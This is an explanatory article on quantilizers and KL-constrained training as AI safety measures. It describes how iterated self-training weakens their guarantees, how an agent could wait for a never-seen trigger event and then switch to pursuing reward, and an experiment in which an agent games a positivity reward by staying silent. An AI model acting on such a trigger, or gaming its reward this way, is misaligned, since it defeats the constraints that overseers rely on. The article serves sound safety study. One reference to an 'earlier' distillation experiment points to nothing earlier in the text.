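A quantilizer is a proposed kind of agent that limits how strongly it optimizes its reward. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the idea in 2016. The agent starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of seizing resources. If the trusted distribution makes this very unlikely, a quantilizer is less likely than a maximizer to do it, even if it would score well.

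No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any harm with a cost of zero or more,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the trusted distribution.

The guarantee holds even if developers don't know what the harm is or can't measure it. If one in a million actions from the trusted distribution leads to a disaster, then at most one in 10,000 actions will when a quantilizer picks from the top 1%.

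A self-training loop that keeps the top fraction q of its outputs is a quantilizer in its first round, with the base model as the trusted distribution. The next round takes the top fraction of the new model's outputs, so it can multiply the cost by 1/q again. After t refitted rounds,

expected cost ≤ q^(−t) · expected cost under the base model.

With q = 0.1, a disaster that happened once in a million outputs could happen once in a thousand after three rounds. After six rounds, the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer rules out anything. These are upper limits, and the disaster becomes more common only if it ranks highly. If the ranking stays fixed and has no ties, t exact rounds are the same as a single quantilizer with fraction q^t, because the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. With an exact pass/fail filter, the limit doesn't grow after the first round.

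Iteration also reduces the computation needed for strong selection. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that quantilizing a language model is worth the computation, since finding an output in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples. Three rounds at q = 0.1 reach the same level with about 30 samples per training example, so the computation needed for sampling does less to limit a self-training loop.

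*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* discusses a similar loop, in which a model learns from its own attempts and aims for a fixed percentile of past rewards, so the target rises as the model improves. The essay warns that such a model could come to treat deception and reward hacking as normal. It says this behavior may take a long time to become common, which could give people a chance to correct it, but might also arise suddenly. As a safeguard, it suggests always taking a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from people.

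Keeping half of the training data human slows the narrowing, but may not stop it if the agent aims for the top of the mixture. Suppose the other half comes from the latest model, and the agent always aims for the top 5%. As the model improves, more of the highest-scoring examples come from its half of the data. With exact training and no ties, after three rounds the agent would be working in the top 1/2,100 of the original human distribution, compared with the top 1/8,000 without any human data.

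Quantilizers also have problems without iterated training. MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks separately from the top 10% for each of two decisions, a harm that requires both choices can become 100 times as likely. After three rounds of training, that harm can become up to a million times as likely.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a model trained on human text might imitate a person with bad intentions, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a good person. If the base model does this fairly often, its expected cost is already high, and a bound of 1/q times that cost offers little protection.

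### A tie to an imperfect imitator

A KL constraint to a fixed base model can fail even if the trained model stays within the limit. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a base model that learned to imitate trusted people. A base model that imitates people well rarely gives a low probability to things they actually do, but it can still give some probability to things they would never do.

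For example, suppose trusted people never take some action and the base model takes it 1% of the time. KL(people‖base) is only 0.01 nats. A trained model identical to the base model has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the people.

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the behavior of the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data so far, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event occurs, then switches to pursuing reward. Because that event has never occurred, the data provide no evidence against the longer program, and the imitator has to give it some weight.

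A trained agent can wait for such an event and then make the switch. Its total KL divergence depends on how many extra bits the second program takes, which can be few if the event, the reward and the remaining details of the switch are simple to describe. If the second program took 100 extra bits, the total would be at most about 69 nats, no matter how long the agent went on pursuing reward. For comparison, the model in the six-round distillation experiment described earlier drifted by about 730 nats on a 10,000-token solution.

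More training data helps very little. It rules out switches triggered by events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

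Researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on the model played a teacher, and the unmodified model played a student. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the agent could collect many such replies in one conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, after which the base model assigned high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent also tended towards silence, but less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's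 in 84.7%.

This is bad teaching rather than power-seeking, and it confirms only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but the experiment doesn't show that high-reward behavior is simple in general. It does show that a modest limit on KL divergence can allow a large, lasting change in behavior. When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the same total limit, the share of silent turns stayed about the same or rose. They therefore recommend that developers consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

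Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible explanations of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the explanations differ, these probabilities can add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the explanations include the correct one, a model that stays within a KL limit of this imitator also stays within that limit of the people. The researchers knew of no practical way to build such an imitator, and its caution could limit how far a system surpasses people.

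In a self-training loop, the guarantee would also depend on whom the system imitates. If developers refitted the imitator to the latest model's outputs after each round, the limit would keep each model close only to its predecessor, and drift could still accumulate. To hold later models close to the original people, the imitator would have to continue learning from those people.
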